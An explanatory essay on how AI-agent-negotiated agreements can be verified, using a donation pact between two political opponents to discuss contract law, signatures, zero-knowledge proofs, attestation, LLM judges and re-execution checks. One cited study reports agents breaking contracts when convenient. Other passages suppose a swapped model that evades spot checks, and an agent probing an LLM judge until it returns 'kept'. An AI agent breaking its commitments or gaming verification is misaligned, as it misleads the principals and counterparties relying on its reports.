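# Verifying that an agreement negotiated by AI agents has been kept

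## What has to be shown when an AI agent signs an agreement

An AI agent is a software system that acts for a person or organisation, its principal, by searching, sending messages, spending money or accepting terms without asking for approval at each step. When two agents negotiate an agreement, each principal receives a promise from the other side, the counterparty, and has to find out whether the counterparty kept it. Verifying an agreement means producing evidence of whether it was kept that a sceptical reader can check. This reader, the verifier, may be the counterparty, a third party whom both sides trust, or a program.

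### Cheap bargaining and expensive checking

Economists use the term transaction costs for the effort of finding a partner, settling terms and enforcing them. Ronald Coase argued that if these costs were low enough, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict by a private deal, without a regulator. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, applies this argument to AI agents in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay he wrote in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, a delivery truck's agent plans a route past the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent has posted a price for diesel fumes on that street, and the truck's agent works out whether paying it is cheaper than a detour. Krier thinks bargaining that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies in computation.

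Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. Because an agent's time is nearly free, it can run many negotiations at once and start them far in advance. They imagine an agent that begins negotiating in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research, built a programme on the same idea. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) points out that nobody today drafts a contract over £0.02 of pollution, but two agents could.

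Suppose a deal would leave the two sides better off by S dollars in total, negotiating it costs N, and checking and enforcing it costs V. The deal is worth making only if S > N + V. If N is $500 and V is $300, no deal worth less than $800 is worth making. If agents reduce N to almost nothing, deals worth between about $300 and $800 become worth making, but those worth less than $300 still aren't. Further improvements in negotiation would then add almost no deals, because the threshold depends almost entirely on V.

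Krier grants that enforcing some of these contracts might cost more than they are worth, and he hopes that reputation systems and automated escrow (money that a third party or a program holds until a stated condition is met) will turn enforcement into "near-instantaneous computational verification". But in his example of a truck company that refuses to pay the fee its own agent accepted, he relies on the courts. Shahidi and colleagues go further and expect agents to sharply reduce the cost of enforcing commitments, but they do not describe how one party would check the other's performance. They are right about part of the monitoring, since an agent can read a thousand bank statements at little cost. However, it cannot read a statement that the other side withholds, and it may not be able to tell whether an account is missing. The party with a reason to distort the evidence is usually the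 one that holds it, and much of the evidence is private.

ARIA comes closest to treating all this as an engineering problem. Its thesis includes credible commitments, in which an agent binds itself to future actions in a way that others can verify. It also splits an agent's work into four parts: gathering the user's requirements, negotiating, designing a secure protocol, and reporting. Reporting includes proof of what the agent did, but ARIA describes it as something the agent owes its own user, and a counterparty has less reason to believe the same report. ARIA expects to put most of its effort into negotiation and protocol design. It is backing the programme with nearly £50m. The programme's test ground, where agents will trade and pay one another under attack from rival teams, is due to open in early 2027 under the current plan.

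### The agreement between Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben support opposite sides of a political campaign. Money that she gives to her side and money that he gives to his partly cancel out, so both may prefer a deal in which neither funds the campaign and both fund something they agree is good. Their agents negotiate and settle on three clauses for one tax year:

- (a) each gives at least 5% of adjusted gross income to an agreed relief charity;
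- (b) neither gives to their own side's campaign;
- (c) each proves by a set date that they have kept (a) and (b).

Adjusted gross income, a line on the US federal tax return, is total income minus certain deductions that the law lists. Ana's is $120,000, so she owes the charity 0.05 × $120,000 = $6,000. She gives $6,500, which would be enough for any income up to $130,000. She would rather not tell Ben what she earns.

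The clauses call for different kinds of evidence. Clause (a) concerns an income and a payment, both of which leave records. Clause (b) concerns the absence of a payment, and nobody issues a receipt for a gift that never happened. Clause (c) turns on a date. Before Ben can rely on any of them, he needs answers to four questions, and Ana needs the same answers about him:

1. Whom does the agreement bind: Ana, her agent, the company that runs the agent, or nobody?
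2. What exactly did Ana promise?
3. What has Ana done since?
4. Can Ana still undo it?

A signature helps with the first two. It cannot help with the third, because the agents sign before the year's gifts take place, and the signature is the same whether Ana later gives $6,500 or nothing. It cannot help with the fourth either, because after signing, Ana can still give her agent new instructions, replace it, or donate to the campaign herself through her banking app.

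### Whom an agent's signature binds

Lawmakers settled much of the first question before language models existed. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a template statute for American states from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that initiates an action or responds to one "without review or action by an individual". According to the drafters' preface, such machines "will bind the user of the machine", whether or not a human reviewed the particular transaction. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Act, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. Under section 14, which appears in Minnesota's code as *Automated Transactions* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes), two electronic agents can form a contract even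 if no individual knew what they were doing or read the terms they reached. Ordinary contract law then determines what those terms are.

The Act is based on the view that an agent is a tool with no will of its own, so whoever uses it is responsible for the results. In its official comments, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws allowed for programs that learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and left courts free to interpret the Act's definition of an agent accordingly. Greenwood and Stern, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, reach a similar conclusion through the law of agency, under which an agent's acts bind the principal if they fall within the authority the principal gave.

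The two routes can give different results when an agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose Ana told her agent to go no higher than 5% and it signed for 10%. If the agent is a tool, she is responsible for what it did. If agency law governs, a court would first ask how much authority she had given it, or had let Ben believe she had given it. The Act does not settle the matter, because it leaves to other law whether a given electronic record counts as Ana's. Shahidi and colleagues write that the wider question of who should bear the cost when an agent causes harm "remains contested".

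For contracts across borders, the nearest equivalent is the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, adopted in July 2024 (UN Information Service, 2024). A model law has force only where a legislature enacts it. This one covers both forming and performing contracts, including with systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner". That description fits language models, whose output can differ from one run to the next. One article covers how a system's actions are attributed, and another covers unexpected actions. UNCITRAL's reason for legislating, given in a working paper, was that an autonomous system's actions can be hard to explain or trace to the will of a particular party, which had led people to question whether such contracts were valid.

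Ana and Ben may fall outside these rules. The American Act applies only to transactions that relate to business, commercial or governmental affairs. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wanted "commercial" read broadly, and its comments include a private sale of a $2,000 car through an auction site. But Ana isn't selling Ben anything, and two people who promise each other to give to charity and stay out of a campaign are probably not engaged in commerce, though a lawyer could argue otherwise. Falling outside the Act would not void their agreement. The Act mainly removes rules that require paper and ink, and general contract law would still decide whether they have a deal. Even so, Ben should be slow to rely on a court, and legal fees could use up much of the $6,000 at stake.

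### Fixing the text and the signer

The second question, what exactly Ana promised, has a good technical answer, which rests on two tools.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any length into 256 bits, which programs usually display as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. If Ben's copy of the agreement has "4%" where Ana's has "5%", the two fingerprints will look unrelated, and the agents can catch the mismatch by comparing 64 characters. A hash does not always hide what went into it. If Ana published the hash of the bare number 120000, Ben could find the number by hashing every whole number up to a million. To prevent this, she would have to add a long random string to the number before hashing it.

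A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The signing program computes the mark from the secret key and, in most schemes, the hash of the file. The checking program takes the file, the mark and the public key, and returns "valid" or "invalid". If Ana's agent signs the agreement and Ben then changes her 5% to 10%, the check on the altered text fails, and he cannot make a valid new mark without her key.

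This identifies a text and a key. Linking the key to Ana takes a further step, because a legal signature is not the same as a cryptographic one. Under the Uniform Act, an electronic signature requires a person to adopt the mark with the intent to sign. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws notes in its comments that a name at the end of an email can be enough, while someone may use a private key only to access a system, without signing anything. The Act also attaches no legal presumption to a cryptographic check, which is one of several ways to prove where a record came from. If a thief had Ana's key, the checking program would still return "valid". Ben can therefore use the signature to answer the first two questions only once he has good evidence that the key was Ana's, or her agent's, to use.

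### Evidence about what the other side cannot see

For the third question, Ben needs evidence about Ana's private finances, and perhaps about a program on a machine he does not control. Her tax return would provide some of this evidence, but it would also show him her wages, investments and family circumstances. Two techniques can reduce how much she has to reveal.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. Greenwood and Stern illustrate it with a magic door that opens only to a secret password. The prover shows that she can open it without saying the word. In a fuller version of the story, the door is deep inside a cave, where a left and a right passage meet. Ana goes in by one of them while Ben looks away. He then calls out "left" or "right" at random, and she has to come out on that side. If she knows the password,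 she can always do this, going through the door when necessary. If she doesn't, she can do it only when she happened to go in on the side he calls, which is half the time. Her chance of passing 20 rounds in a row without the password is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so if she passes them all, Ben can be confident that she knows it. He learns nothing about the password itself. A film of the scene wouldn't convince a friend of his, because Ben and an accomplice could have agreed on the calls beforehand.

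Practical systems replace the cave with algebra, and many replace Ben's random calls with the output of a hash function, so Ana can send one file that anybody can check later. The hidden data would be the figures on her tax return, and the statement would be that her gift is at least 5% of her income. The proof only covers the figures she enters, so she could make an equally valid proof from a forged return unless someone Ben trusts has signed the figures first.

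The other technique relies on hardware called a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a running program from the owner of the machine. Suppose that in the earlier negotiation, Ana and Ben each had a private limit on how much they would give. Both agents could send their limits to a program in such an environment on Ben's computer, and the program would output only whether both limits were at least 5%. The processor is built to stop Ben from reading Ana's limit out of its memory, even though he owns the computer.

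Ana's agent has no reason to send her limit to a machine on Ben's word alone, so it uses remote attestation to check which program the machine is running. The machine's processor computes a hash of the program it has loaded and signs a statement containing that hash, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Ana's agent checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program whose code both sides have read. If Ben had swapped in a version that keeps a copy of her limit, the hash would differ and her agent would refuse to send anything. Attestation only identifies the program, so people still have to read or test it to establish whether it is any good. Attestation also depends on the manufacturer's honesty and on how well the chip resists attack by someone with physical access to it.

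That dependence is one reason ARIA rates such hardware as less secure than what it calls programmable cryptography, a family of techniques that includes zero-knowledge proofs. The hardware is practical now, while the cryptography is still too slow or expensive for many uses. ARIA therefore suggests hardware for low-stakes agreements, and cryptography for more serious ones where the computation is light or the parties can accept the overhead. Clause (a) requires only one multiplication and one comparison, so Ana can probably use cryptography there, even with the added work of checking a signature on the underlying figures.

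## Writing terms that can be checked later

Checking clause (a) takes one multiplication and one comparison, but only after someone has decided which payments count as gifts, which figure counts as income, and whose word Ben will accept on both. The agents have to settle these questions before they sign, because afterwards each side knows which reading favours it.

### From a sentence to a test

The agents start by splitting the agreement into clauses, each of which a party can keep or break by itself. "Each gives 5% and stays out of the campaign" would be two clauses, because Ana could do one and not the other. For every clause they then write down:

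- the data it depends on;
- who vouches for that data;
- the test, which takes the data and comes out true or false (programmers call this a predicate);
- the deadline for the proof;
- what follows if no proof arrives.

The last item is easy to forget, but without it a party who broke the agreement can stay silent. Suppose Ana and Ben each put a $4,000 deposit into escrow and lose it if their proof does not arrive. The agents still have to decide where a lost deposit goes. If Ana's went to Ben, he would gain by making it hard for her to provide proof. If it went to the relief charity, she would hardly mind losing it. An organisation that neither of them cares about would be a better choice.

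Since 5% is one twentieth, the test for clause (a) can be "20 × gifts is at least adjusted gross income". Ana's gifts were $6,500, and 20 × $6,500 is $130,000, which is more than her income of $120,000, so the test passes. Multiplying by 20 avoids fractions and arguments about rounding. It also suits zero-knowledge proof systems, which work with whole numbers. The charity vouches for the gifts, and the tax authority or a preparer both sides trust vouches for the income.

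Ana could still pass this test without giving anything, because adjusted gross income can be negative in a year of large business losses, and 20 × 0 is more than −5,000. A minimum gift in dollars would fix that. The agents should also subtract refunds, in case the charity returns the money in January. Most Americans file their returns by mid-April of the following year, but they can get an extension to mid-October. A proof date of 1 November is therefore safer than 1 May, which would put an honest late filer in breach.

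### A promise not to act

Clause (b) is harder to check because a gift Ana didn't make leaves no record. A bank statement without campaign payments shows only that none came from that account. To prove she kept the whole promise, she would have to produce statements for every account, card and payment app she uses, show that the list is complete, and account for her cash. Ben could prove a breach with a single donation record.

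The agents therefore have to replace the promise with something narrower. One option is to test whether three named accounts made no payments to any committee on a specified list during the tax year, with the banks vouching for the statements. Passing this test would rule out only those payments. Ana could still have given her brother $500 to donate in his own name.

Another option is for Ana to sign a declaration that she gave nothing and leave her deposit in escrow for another year. If Ben finds a record of a gift in that time, she loses the deposit. Otherwise she gets it back without having to prove anything. With a $4,000 deposit and a one-in-four chance of discovery, the expected loss from making a gift would be $1,000, which may be enough to deter a small donation. Neither option proves that clause (b), as the agents first wrote it, was kept.

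### Whether the agreement changed anything

Even if Ben could see every payment Ana made, he would not know whether she would have behaved the same way without him. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) separates these two worries using a similar case. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity that is fighting a bill in Congress, and her coworker Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity that supports it. An onlooker points out that their gifts would cancel out. Both would rather see the $2,000 go to Oxfam, so they agree to give it there instead. The planned gifts don't have to be equal. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could still redirect $1,000 each to Oxfam, and he would give his remaining $9,000 to the gun control charity.

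Rebecca needs what Ord calls factual trust, confidence that Christopher will send the $1,000 to Oxfam. She also needs counterfactual trust, confidence that he would not have sent it without the agreement. If he had always meant to send it, she has given up her lobbying money and got nothing in return. Ordinary trade seldom raises this problem, because a greengrocer would not otherwise give a customer the vegetables.

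For factual trust, Ord suggests donation receipts at the end of the tax year, repeated deals so that cheating ends a valuable arrangement, and money in escrow. He offers much less for counterfactual trust, where he thinks contract law "seems to be powerless". People may not know what they would have done. He thinks the problem is smallest when the deal is short, such as a year, and the parties are friends or have a known moral character. Ana and Ben's agreement lasts a year, but strangers matched by agents are not friends and don't know each other's moral character.

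Suppose Ana already gives the relief charity $4,800 every year, or 4% of her income. Her $6,500 satisfies clause (a), but the agreement increased her giving by only $1,700. If she never gives to campaigns, clause (b) doesn't change what she does, and Ben has given up his donation in return for very little.

The agents can deal with part of this by agreeing on a baseline, a figure for what each party would have done without the deal. Past giving is the easiest source. They could require this year's gifts to exceed the average of the last three years by at least $1,500, a test Ana would pass with $1,700. For clause (b), each party could prove before signing that they gave at least $1,000 to their own side at the last comparable election. This is much easier to prove than the absence of a gift, because past gifts have records.

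Past giving is a poor guide when the candidates or someone's circumstances change, and people can also manipulate it. Ord gives the example of someone who attaches no moral value to animals and starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Taking the baseline from years before either party could have expected a deal makes such manipulation harder. The parties could also pay an outside evaluator to estimate the baseline. Evaluators in California's carbon-offset programme do something similar when they estimate what emissions would have been without a project and subtract the actual emissions. Both methods produce a number to check compliance against, but it is still an estimate.

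Repledge, a website that appeared before the 2012 American presidential election, planned instead to have users pay first, naming a party and an alternative charity. The site would send the matched sums from the two sides to the charities and the surplus to whichever party had raised more. Someone who only pretended to want to fund the Republicans would therefore risk funding them. A user's willingness to take that risk is some evidence of what they would otherwise have done, though not much if they are confident of a match. The site closed before it made any trades. Its founder had asked the Federal Election Commission for legal advice, and the commissioners had split 3–3.

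### Tying the prose to the program

The finished terms might look like this, with 1 November as the deadline for every proof that Ana owes:

| Clause | Data | Who vouches | Test | If no proof arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) gift | gifts, income | charity; tax authority or preparer | 20 × gifts ≥ income | Ana loses her deposit |
| (a) baseline | gifts in this year and the last three | charity | increase over the average ≥ $1,500 | Ana loses her deposit |
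| (b) accounts | statements of three accounts | banks | no payment to a listed committee | Ana loses her deposit |
| (b) declaration | any donation record Ben finds within a further year | whoever issued the record | no gift from Ana to her side | Ana keeps her deposit |

Clause (c) needs no row because it supplies the deadline and the penalties. The agents put the prose, the tests, the list of committees and the public keys of everyone who vouches for data into one file, hash it, and sign the hash. They should also state whether the prose or the program prevails if the two conflict.

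People have been joining legal prose to machine-readable terms since the 1990s. In *Why the Ricardian Contract Came About*, Ian Grigg traces his version to an early 1995 finance class on the zero coupon bond, a promise to pay a sum on a date. Even this simple bond may need terms on takeovers and repurchases that no database field can hold. *The Ricardian Contract* describes his solution, a single text file that people can read and programs can parse. The issuer signs the file and includes in it the keys for checking the signature, and every later payment record contains the file's hash.

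Grigg wanted to stop what he calls frog-boiling, in which the stronger party changes the terms little by little. Any change to the file changes its hash, so it no longer matches the hash in records that users already hold. Grigg used an older hash function, SHA-1, but researchers have since produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a new agreement should use SHA-256. A hash would also help Ben, because if the charity prints the agreement's hash on Ana's receipt, she cannot use one gift of $6,500 to satisfy five different counterparties.

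Grigg's contract was a standard offer from an issuer to whoever held the instrument, and the part meant for programs to read was mostly data. The name is now often used for prose linked to code that carries out its terms. In 2026, the companies ClawBank and Shodai said that two incorporated AI agents had negotiated, signed and executed such a contract. According to the cryptocurrency news outlet Unchained, the agents agreed on scope, price, deadlines and acceptance terms, signed through an ordinary e-signature service, and linked the document to a program on Shodai's system. ClawBank's founder said he had told the agents only to find another legal entity and buy or sell something. They chose a logo, and the contract had a single milestone. All of this is the companies' account of their own products, and a co-founder of Shodai described both counterparties as ClawBank's agents. It is some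 evidence that the software can complete these steps, but it doesn't show how well such a contract works when the parties disagree.

### Clauses that need judgement

A program can't calculate whether a logo is good enough. Ana and Ben would have the same problem with a clause that sends the money to "the closest equivalent" if the agreed charity closes. They can instead name an expert when they sign, and make the test "the expert signed the word 'kept' by 1 November". A program can then check the signature, but not whether the expert judged well. The agents should also name a substitute, since an expert may die, refuse or take a bribe.

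The expert could also be a language model. In *Generative Gap Filling*, the law professors Arbel and Hoffman (2026) propose "Choice of Model" clauses, which specify the model, its version, the tools it can use and the prompt. To test how well models infer what parties wanted, they hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked models, lay readers and experienced lawyers to predict it from the rest. The models were right 88% of the time, compared with 59% for the lawyers and about half for the lay readers, which was twice the rate of chance.

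That is impressive, but guessing a missing term is a different task from judging whether someone's conduct met a term. The models were nearly perfect on commercially normal terms but right only about 60% of the time on idiosyncratic ones, and a donation pact between political opponents is much closer to the idiosyncratic kind.

A company may retire the chosen model before a dispute arises. Arbel and Hoffman would let a clause that names no version cover later ones, and would require parties who want a fixed version to say so. It would be safer to choose a model whose weights anyone can download, with both sides keeping a copy and the agreement including its hash. Arbel and Hoffman also cite tests in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs of identical prompts, even with settings meant to remove randomness. The clause could therefore require ten runs and refer the dispute to a person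 if fewer than eight verdicts match. Adding other models helps less than one might expect, because their errors are strongly correlated. In another test, on 119 contracts, a panel of models that needed a strict majority gave no answer on eight.

Scholars disagree about how much the wording of the question matters. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi argues that models are too sensitive to phrasing to serve as judges. Arbel and Hoffman recalculated his results for one model, GPT-4.1, across 2,000 rephrasings of each of five hard cases. In two cases, the verdict changed in at most 3% of the rephrasings, but in another two, the verdicts split almost evenly. If Ana and Ben disagree, their case is more likely to be a hard one.

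Both agents can run the model on imagined disputes before signing, and Arbel and Hoffman expect sophisticated parties to do so. This would expose many gaps while they are still easy to fix. However, Ana's agent could later use the same access to try different presentations of her evidence until one produces "kept". The clause should therefore specify the prompt and the form of the evidence as well as the model.

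### Keeping the terms themselves private

Ana and Ben may want a program to release their deposits automatically without publishing a political bargain. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, that holds money and pays it out under coded conditions. On most blockchains anyone can read those conditions. Liu and Green (2025), in *zk-agreements*, combine three parts to hide them: private evaluation of whether the parties complied, a zero-knowledge proof, and a smart contract that settles the money. Their abstract names secure two-party computation for the evaluation, but the construction they go on to describe uses a trusted execution environment. It works as follows:

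1. The parties translate their prose into a data model and code, using open-source tools from the Accord Project.
2. They hash the result and both sign it.
3. They choose a secret k and compute Hash(k ‖ d), where d is a digest of the signed contract and ‖ means joining the two end to end. They publish this value, called a commitment, and lock up the money. The smart contract adds the commitment to a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes in pairs until one remains, so that a short chain of hashes can prove that an entry is in the tree.
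4. An evaluator collects the data and sends it to the trusted execution environment, where the contract's code computes a compliance ratio between 0 and 1.
5. The environment produces a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a secret and a signed contract matching some commitment in the tree, without revealing which.
6. The smart contract checks the proof, and checks that nobody has used Hash(k) before, which prevents anyone from collecting twice. It then pays the ratio's share of the money to one party and the rest to the other.

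Liu and Green give the example of a rental deposit of 2 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. At the end of the lease, the landlord submits the hash of an inspection report. If the tenant approves the report, the tenant gets the whole deposit back, and the ratio of the refund to the deposit is 1. If the tenant disputes it, a human arbitrator judges the condition of the flat and signs a division of the money. The code then checks the signature and that the shares add up to 2 ether. If the arbitrator awards the tenant 1.5 ether, the ratio is 0.75.

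A laptop took 0.26 seconds to produce the proof for the commitment and 2.18 seconds to produce the proof for the settlement. Checking either proof took under 0.3 seconds. Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas. Recording the commitment used about 1.2 million units and settlement used about 350,000. Together they used roughly as much gas as 74 plain transfers, at about 21,000 units each.

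The privacy is limited because the amount, the parties' public keys and the final ratio are sent to the smart contract publicly, so Ana and Ben should create new keys for the purpose. More importantly, the proof takes the ratio as given and does not redo the evaluation. The ratio's correctness depends on the data and on the trusted execution environment, and Liu and Green assume that nobody physically tampers with the chip. If the tenant approves a false inspection report, the system processes it just as it would a true one.

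### Precise terms that miss the point

The rental example also shows how exact code can go wrong. Liu and Green's settlement step pays the share set by the ratio to the "seller", so the program works only if the tenant is entered as the seller. A drafter could easily enter the tenant as the buyer, because the tenant is the paying customer. The landlord would then receive the full "refund", and every signature and proof would still be valid.

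*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes gaps in contracts that proofreading can't fix. "Deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" looks complete, but neither side means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. Contracts leave such gaps because people cannot foresee every case, drafting for the rare ones costs more than it is worth, and courts cannot verify some of the relevant facts. A party may also keep quiet about a risk because raising it would reveal private information.

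Clause (a) has gaps of this kind. If Ana sells a business and her income jumps to $400,000 for one year, she owes the charity $20,000, which neither side may have intended. If a newspaper exposes the charity as a fraud in August, she must still pay it to meet the test.

Adding tests can make matters worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on economic research on jobs where an employer can measure only some of the tasks. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. Likewise, a strict test on campaign donations gives Ana a reason to volunteer 200 hours instead, or to give to an allied group that isn't on the list, either of which Ben might mind more than a $500 cheque.

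The usual reply is that no contract works alone, because courts and social norms supply implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker paid only for each box carried across a room. When a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it because of an implied term against breaking things, but a robot rewarded only for boxes knocks it over. Like the robot, a program that tests clause (a) has no implied terms to go on, which is a good reason to keep the prose in the file and let someone overrule the program. Since Ana and Ben are unlikely to go to court over $6,000, they would need to name an arbitrator who can excuse a failure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that parties sometimes do better to leave a gap in the contract for a third party to fill later, when that person will know more. However, the arbitrator's fee adds to the cost of checking, and a promise that the arbitrator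 can excuse is worth less to Ben.

Arbel and Hoffman reply that the text contains more of the parties' intentions than scholars assumed, so a reader can often use it to fill the gap. Their results support this for ordinary commercial deals. For a deal as unusual as Ana and Ben's, they would want the parties to have opted in through a Choice of Model clause before anyone relied on a model.

Drafting takes AI agents almost no effort, but so far they don't write longer contracts that cover more cases. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested language-model agents on contracts that run over time and depend on events. The agents left out contingencies they could have written in plain language, and their contracts were worth less to the parties than those of a simple rule-based negotiator. They also broke the contracts when it was convenient.

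## Showing which agent signed and what it did

When Ben checks the signature on the agreement, he learns only that the signer held a certain secret key. The signer could be the agent that negotiated with his, a different program that Ana swapped in afterwards, or Ana herself. Ben may care which it was if, for example, he took the deal because Ana's agent runs a program that people he trusts have read, and that will send $6,500 to the charity in December unless someone stops it. He would then want evidence that this program signed the agreement, and later that it paid.

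Many organisations could not tell which of their own agents had acted. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. A signature made with a shared key can identify the group that uses the key, but not which member signed.

### Tying a signature to a program

Remote attestation helps Ben only if something connects the program that the processor identifies to the key on the agreement. Suppose Ana's agent runs in a trusted execution environment on a hosting company's server. The connection takes seven steps:

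1. Reviewers whom both sides trust read the agent's source code, compile it and publish the hash of the result.
2. The server loads the program, and the processor hashes what it has loaded. Engineers call this hash the measurement.
3. The program generates a new pair of keys inside the environment and never releases the secret one.
4. Ben's agent sends a random number. The program hashes that number together with its public key and hands the result to the processor.
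5. The processor signs a statement containing the measurement and the hash from step 4, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
6. The program uses its secret key to sign the hash of the agreement.
7. Ben's agent checks the processor's signature, compares the measurement with the reviewers' hash, recomputes the hash from step 4, and checks the signature on the agreement.

Without step 4, Ana could show Ben a genuine statement about the reviewed program and then sign with a key she keeps on her laptop. The random number stops her from reusing a statement made before she changed the program. Step 1 works only if compiling the same source code always produces the same file, which developers have to arrange deliberately. Researchers with physical access to a machine have defeated attestation, so a server in a data centre that neither party controls is better than one in Ana's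 house.

The processor's statement doesn't mention Ana. To connect the agent to herself, she has to sign its public key with her own key and state what the agent may agree to, such as gifts of up to 5% of her income. In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build this link into the agent's identifier. They derive the identifier from a hash of the agent's program, a hash of its settings, its user's identifier and a readable name, and record it on a blockchain.

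Their agent also compares the face in front of the camera with a stored template and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the two match. As they state it, the proof shows only that two sufficiently similar templates exist, not that a camera captured either of them, so someone who had copied Ana's template might be able to enter it twice.

### What the measurement covers

How much of the agent the measurement fixes depends on how the developer built it:

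| Part of Ana's agent | Does the measurement fix it? |
|---|---|
| Program code | Yes |
| Model weights (the numbers a model learned in training), on the same machine | Yes, if the reviewed code checks their hash before using them |
| Model weights, on another company's servers | No, only the model's name and address |
| System prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | Yes, if it is in the code or the code checks its hash |
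| Tools | Local tools, if the code checks their hashes; for outside services, only the name and description |
| Later messages and memory | No |

The third row describes many agents in use. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) notes that deployed agents are often fairly simple programs that send requests to another company's model. Ben then has to trust that company to run the model it names. For such agents, the paper proposes an Agent Identity Document, which lists the model, every tool, and hashes of the code that builds requests and reads replies. For each part, the document also gives the method of proof and what a verifier needs to check it, such as a public key. The hash of the whole document serves as the agent's identity, so Ben knows before signing what evidence he can expect later.

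Tools need to be checked separately from the agent's program because many agents acquire them while running. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) gives the example of an agent with a certificate for writing and testing code that acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its program hasn't changed, so the program hash in Binding Agent ID would stay the same. Zhou's certificate therefore includes a hash of the full tool list. Before the agent gets access to anything, a checking program hashes the current list and compares the result with the hash in the certificate. If they differ, it refuses access until a person or organisation approves the new tool.

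The check adds little time to a tool call. In Zhou's prototype, verifying the certificate took 0.097 milliseconds, and all the checks and record-keeping together added about 0.62 milliseconds to a call that normally takes 50 to 500. These figures come from a company preprint and measure the author's own software, but verifying a few signatures is fast on any modern computer. A slower version, which takes about 14 milliseconds, lets an agent prove that its tools match its certificate without revealing the whole list of tools.

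When a tool's code is secret, Zhou hashes only its public description, so a payment service could change what its software does without affecting the certificate. Zhou also leaves conversations, memories and user instructions out of the hash, because otherwise every new message would invalidate the certificate. So if Ana tells her agent in March to cancel the December gift, the certificate stays valid. Otsuka and colleagues write that a credential that verifies what an agent is "cannot guarantee what it will *do*".

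### Showing that a computation ran as claimed

Attestation at signing describes the program that Ana's agent started with. Ben may also need evidence about a particular output. If the agreement names a language model to judge whether Ana kept a clause, Ben should know that the named model produced the verdict from the agreed prompt and evidence before he accepts it.

One way to show what an agent did is to run the whole computation in trusted hardware, which signs the result. Another is a succinct proof, a short cryptographic proof that a given program produced a given output. Checking the proof is usually much faster than repeating the work. A succinct proof can also be zero-knowledge, which means it hides the inputs. The simplest method is re-execution, in which someone else runs the program again and compares the results. A committee can repeat every run, or only those that someone challenges.

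Grigor and colleagues give rough costs for each, relative to running the program once without proof:

| Method | Cost | What Ben has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | 1 to 1.3 times | The chip's maker and its protections |
| Succinct proof | 100 to 10,000 times | The cryptography |
| Re-execution by a committee | One run per member | An honest majority |
| Re-execution after a challenge | About 1 time if nobody objects | An honest majority, and someone who checks and objects |

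The high multiple hardly matters for the simple arithmetic in clause (a), but it is prohibitive for a language model, which does billions of operations for each word it writes.

At the end of 2025, Grigor and colleagues wrote that such proofs were practical only for small and medium-sized networks, up to about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They cited a time of about 15 seconds to prove one output of a network with 61,000 parameters, which is roughly a million times smaller than modern language models.

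Zhou credits Binding Agent ID with proving every step of a model with 7 billion parameters in about 120 seconds. Lin and colleagues' own results don't support this. Their proof shows that a reply came from the named server and that the agent's program handled it correctly, but it doesn't cover the model's computation. On an Apple M1 machine, they needed 15 seconds to prove the face match, 31 for the agent's settings and 38 to 40 for each turn of a conversation, so proving a three-turn conversation would take about 163 seconds. Each proof includes a check of the one before, which fixes the order of events, and Ben could verify the last one in 93 milliseconds.

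### Running the model again

Re-execution suits arithmetic because any two working computers will get the same answer. It suits language models less well because the same model can give different outputs for the same prompt. Zhou gave 100 prompts to nine models from seven providers, several times each, with the randomness setting at zero, and counted how many character positions matched between two outputs. Two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 matched at 98.7% of positions on average, two runs of GPT-4.1 at 61.7%, and two runs of Kimi K2.5 at 16.9%. Outputs from different models matched at 11.4%.

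The measure is harsh, since one extra word near the start of an answer shifts everything after it. It also misclassifies many pairs. Zhou looked for the threshold that best separated same-model pairs from different-model pairs. At that threshold, the acceptance rate was 57 percentage points higher for same-model pairs than for different-model pairs. A perfect test would have a gap of 100 points. Ben shouldn't conclude from a single mismatch that Ana replaced the model.

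He can learn more from many checks. If a substitute model behaves differently on a share p of prompts, it passes n independent checks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2.3%, the model has about a 1% chance of passing 200 checks. Zhou concludes, with 99% confidence, that a model which passes 200 checks differs on at most 2.3% of prompts. However, Ben is worried about rare misbehavior. A model that misbehaves on one prompt in a thousand, perhaps the one that triggers the December payment, would pass all 200 checks about 82% of the time.

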